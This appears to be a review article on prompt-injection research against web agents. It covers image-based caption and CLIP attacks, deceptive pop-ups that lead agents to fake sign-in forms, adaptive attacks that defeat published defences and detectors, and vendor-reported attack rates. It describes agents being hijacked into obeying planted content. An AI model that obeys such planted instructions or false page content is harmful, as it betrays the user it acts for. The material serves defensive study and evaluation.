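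Jia and colleagues also found that reasoning makes single runs less reliable as evidence. They replayed each task up to the point where the agent first read the planted instruction, then ran the rest several times. Without reasoning, the situation at that point accounted for 91% of the variation in whether a Qwen3 agent obeyed. Reasoning reduced this to 62%, and much more depended on what the agent wrote next. Two runs of a reasoning agent on the same task had different outcomes up to 35% of the time. Anyone who repeats the 2024 experiment with a current reasoning model will need several runs per task to detect a difference of 5 points.

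*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests on web agents, compared six whole open-source designs, running them with seven language models. It excluded failed attacks on tasks that the agent couldn't have completed anyway. In the remaining cases, planted instructions succeeded 8.0% of the time against Skyvern 1.0, which has a single planner, and 39.8% of the time against Skyvern 2.0, which divides planning, acting and checking among several roles. Skyvern 2.0 was also the most capable of the six designs.

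This looks like the 2024 result on a larger scale, but the two versions of Skyvern also differ in how they turn plans into clicks. Skyvern 2.0 uses a language model for this, while Skyvern 1.0 uses fixed rules. Agent-E, which also has several roles, had a rate of 25.2%, lower than the 49.4% for SeeAct, which has a single planner. The number of roles therefore doesn't predict how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. A cleaner test would switch only the checker on and off in a single agent.

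Other evidence suggests that how developers train and arrange models matters more than how much computation they use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with more than 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a defensive prompt made search agents look up more pages, but one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, remained easy to mislead.

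A checker that reads hostile pages can also resist attacks if its developers train it for that job. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a separate model that looks for prompt injection in the pages a web agent visits. When the researchers added an instruction for this model to report that nothing was wrong, its detection rate on the malicious pages didn't fall, and in some cases rose, apparently because the instruction was itself a sign of an attack. The test used one fixed sentence, and an attacker who could experiment against the model might find a better one. The evaluator in the 2024 study had a different job, and a false caption could mislead it without containing any instructions.

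## Defences added around the agent

The captioner attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 31% of tasks when the agent had no defence. Besides evaluators and search, Wu and colleagues tried several simpler defences against it. Warnings in the prompt didn't help, and paraphrasing made little difference. The attack almost stopped working when GPT-4o described every picture itself, but this defence is expensive and leaves the agent vulnerable to the CLIP attack.

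### Warnings and paraphrasing

The safety prompt gave the policy model two rules, each with an example. The model was supposed to follow the user's instructions and ignore malicious ones on the page. If a picture and its text description disagreed, it was supposed to rely on the picture. This prompt did not lower the attack success rate, and neither did an instruction to stop when the model saw a conflict.

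The model may have missed most of the conflicts between captions and pictures. The second rule helps only if the model can process a picture well enough to detect a conflict, and on a crowded page each picture is a thumbnail. The first rule doesn't cover captions that only give a wrong colour or price, since they contain no instructions.

Paraphrasing means rewording untrusted text before the policy model reads it, in the hope that the attack depends on exact wording. With this defence, the captioner attack succeeded in 27.5% of tasks, compared with 31% without it. If Wu and colleagues used all 200 tasks, that is 55 successes instead of 62, and the difference of 3.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5. Paraphrasing also preserves meaning, so a caption that calls an orange motorcycle blue stays false after rewording.

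### Having the main model describe every picture

In the defence that worked, GPT-4o captioned each picture separately, and its caption overrode any conflicting text. This brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero. The safety prompt had included much the same instruction, but in this defence GPT-4o saw each picture by itself and did not have to spot the conflict while choosing an action.

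The June 2024 version of the paper tested a simpler arrangement, in which the policy model wrote all the captions, without a separate captioner. The attack success rates below are for misinforming goals only.

| Policy model | Captioner attack, own captions | CLIP attack, no captions | CLIP attack, own captions | Benign success, own captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5% | 21% | 43% | 77% |
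| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 12% | 32% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6% | 18% | 26% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 18% | 34% | 74% |

The agents lost little or no ability. GPT-4V's benign success rate was 77%, down from 82% with the separate captioner, and the other three models did at least as well as before. The 5% or 6% of captioner attacks that still succeeded may reflect ordinary mistakes that happened to suit the attacker, since GPT-4V never produced the attacker's caption when it described these pictures by themselves.

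Wu and colleagues still did not consider the problem solved, partly because of the cost. Since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures, the agent would often need more than ten extra calls to a large commercial model to read one page.

The other reason is that the CLIP attack can mislead the model that does the checking. When the model describes each picture separately, the altered one is no longer just one part of a busy screenshot. The attack success rate rose for all four models and roughly doubled for GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

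The final version of the paper reports a measured rate of 19% for the CLIP attack on a GPT-4o agent that writes its own captions. This is lower than the 34% in the table because it covers both kinds of goal. The paper also gives an upper bound of 38% for attacks on the consistency check, which Wu and colleagues calculated without running attacked agents. This figure is separate from the 38% that they measured for the tree search agent.

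Self-captioning helps, based on the measured figures. An attacker who had to switch from the captioner attack to the CLIP attack would succeed against GPT-4o in 19% of tasks instead of 31%. This reduction is worthwhile, but it depends on the attacker having nothing better than the 2024 CLIP attack.

### The hope that several parts are harder to fool than one

In June 2024, Wu and colleagues argued from the self-captioning results that misleading several components at once is much harder than misleading one, so developers should check components against each other.

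Six months later, however, results showed that evaluators and value functions, though separate models, didn't protect the agent when they relied on the same false caption as the policy model.

The consistency check gives the agent a second source of information, because GPT-4o receives the picture directly. But an attacker only has to mislead GPT-4o, because the agent uses GPT-4o's description whenever the two descriptions conflict. The attacker would have to mislead both models if the agent refused to act on any disagreement, but then an ordinary captioning mistake could also stop the agent. The 2024 principle may still be right for agents built that way, but the study's experiments didn't test one.

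### Ranking instructions by their source

Wu and colleagues also recommended an instruction hierarchy, which means training a model to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text it finds on a web page. They argued that captions should also rank low because attackers can easily control them.

The researchers guessed that training on an instruction hierarchy made GPT-4o harder to misdirect than GPT-4V, but they ran no experiment that isolated the effect of the training. Their agents also put captions in the same context as the user's request, and a hierarchy is of limited use if the model can't reliably distinguish the sources of the text.

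Later tests of related defences show how an attacker can exploit that confusion. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ, a training method that uses reserved markers to separate instructions from data. Their attack succeeded in every case they tried, often by placing a fake system message in the data. They also tested Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to follow the user's instruction over an injected one. Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded against it, but an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, raised the success rate to 96%.

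These results weaken the case for relying on a learned ranking as the main defence. They don't disprove Wu and colleagues' guess, because neither method is the one OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and none was robust. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two prompting defences let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Three of four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

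All of these attacks used text, and some were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, feedback such as a confidence score. An ordinary seller would have less computing power and feedback. The researchers agree that detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, but they don't accept a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks as evidence of security.

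Google had reached a similar conclusion about its own models in May 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. A fixed set of attacks that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers built new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one still stole a passport number in 94.6% of cases in a calendar scenario. In an email scenario, the best new attack succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0.

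The same report contains the best result for a warning prompt. With a warning, the strongest adaptive attack in the calendar scenario succeeded against Gemini 2.0 only 10.8% of the time. With the warning added to the specially trained Gemini 2.5, the rate was 6.2%. Google's warning had a much narrower purpose than Wu and colleagues' prompts, which failed. It came after the untrusted text and told the model not to reveal the user's private information. Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits their simple test too closely and may not work against more complex attacks. It also has no obvious equivalent for a shopping agent that accepts a false price. Shi and colleagues tested mostly with text and left tests with images to future work.

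### AdaptiveVPI

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents more like those in the 2024 study. It placed pop-ups on copies of pages from ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again or prove that the visitor is human. Its button led to a fake sign-in form, a permission request or a malicious download, and the screenshot did not show the link's address. An attack succeeded if the agent typed anything into the form, granted the permission or requested the file.

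The benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, covers browser agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of page elements, and computer-use agents, which receive only the screenshot. For the adaptive version, a language model rewrote each pop-up up to ten times using feedback from the defence. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
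|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Three warning prompts | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Warning prompts gave no protection even against fixed attacks, which agrees with the 2024 result. Across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both browser and computer-use agents. Fixed attacks averaged about 81% against browser agents and 78% against computer-use agents, because most of the defences failed even before the attacker adapted. Adapting the attack made the most difference against the few defences that had seemed to work, especially SnapGuard.

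Several of the same defences did much better against an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task. SnapGuard, DeAction and two versions of a detector called WARD all reduced successful attacks on the browser agent to zero. They detected blatant instructions but often missed plausible requests, which suggests they would be less effective against captions like those in the 2024 study, most of which contained no explicit instruction.

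Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained the larger WARD detector on their attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser agent, up from 1.1% for both before retraining. An agent that stopped at this many ordinary notices would be close to useless on many shopping sites. Stopping every attack is also less impressive than it looks, because the attack success rates given for comparison are for the fixed pages, and the benchmark reports no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

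The agent in these tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. Without any defence, about nine in ten attacks on it succeeded. Pages that succeeded against it also worked on two other models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, in more than 80% of runs under every defence. The benchmark doesn't show how the largest commercial models would respond. Its attacks use images, since the agent reads the pop-up's text from the screenshot, but the benchmark doesn't cover barely visible changes to pixels like those in the captioner and CLIP attacks.

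### Training agents against a learning attacker

Nasr and colleagues expect training to help more if the attacker keeps improving throughout the training. They base this on earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures failed against new attacks. Training on attacks recomputed at each stage did protect the classifiers, but only against similar attacks.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, applied this idea to agents that read both screenshots and page text. Their attacker inserts content into the page's code, so the same false story appears in the screenshot and the text. On a set of simple web tasks, attacks with a visual part worked far better than text alone. They trained the attacker and the agent against each other. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained agent was substantially harder to attack and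 completed tasks twice as efficiently. The attacker adapted during training and the tests included images, but these were screenshots of altered pages, not photographs with small pixel changes. The attacker could also do more than the seller in the 2024 study, who could not change the page's layout.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, applied such training to a small, 4-billion-parameter agent in a simulated web, where a language model predicts the next page after each action. One model proposed tasks of suitable difficulty, and another was rewarded for inserting notices that made the agent fail tasks it could otherwise complete.

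Training raised the agent's task completion rate without attacks from 74.9% to 81.3%. Under attacks from Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that had played no part in training, the rate rose from 23.0% to 30.7%, so the trained agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks. Better general ability explains only part of the gain under attack, because the completion rate under attack also rose as a fraction of the rate without attacks, from 31% to 38%.

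Not all of those failures are hijackings, because Hashmi and colleagues measured whether the agent finished the user's task, not whether the attacker induced a particular action. The simulator could also make success impossible by removing a button that the task required. Kimi-K3 selected what to insert based on the agent's current page and action, so it could adapt within a task. The agent read only text, so the study offers no evidence about images.

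### Rates that developers publish

The most favourable figures come from Anthropic. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic lists the browser test under robustness against adaptive attackers, which makes the result much stronger than a zero on a fixed set of attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

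Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a more general test of prompt injection. The Decoder reports that after 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had the best result Anthropic had reported until then, was 2.6%. Allowing repeated attempts makes the test harder for a model than a single try, but the attackers may not have adapted to the model's defences.

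An independent test also found very low attack success rates, but with weaker attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in its multi-step browser tests on frontier models, which included 24 attacked runs each for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The attacks came from fixed templates, such as pop-ups and page alerts, so the result doesn't cover adaptive attackers or altered photographs. Zero successes in 24 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of about 12%.

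That benchmark also varied the safety prompt for two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6. The prompt again made no difference, but this time the attacks failed at all four settings, including one that told the model to follow any instructions or notices it saw on the page. The models' resistance most likely comes from their training.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google's May 2025 figures for Gemini 2.5 show how quickly an apparently low attack success rate can rise when the attacker adapts.

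Even a very low rate of prompt injection wouldn't show whether the attacks in the 2024 study still work. Tests of prompt injection mainly measure whether an agent obeys planted instructions, while many of Wu and colleagues' attacks supplied false facts. A model can do well on such a test and still be open to manipulation. Choi's fake product review worked on Opus 4.8, which had a 5.5% rate on Gray Swan's test. A test that uses only planted text would also miss the weakness to altered pictures that Han and colleagues found in open-weight models.
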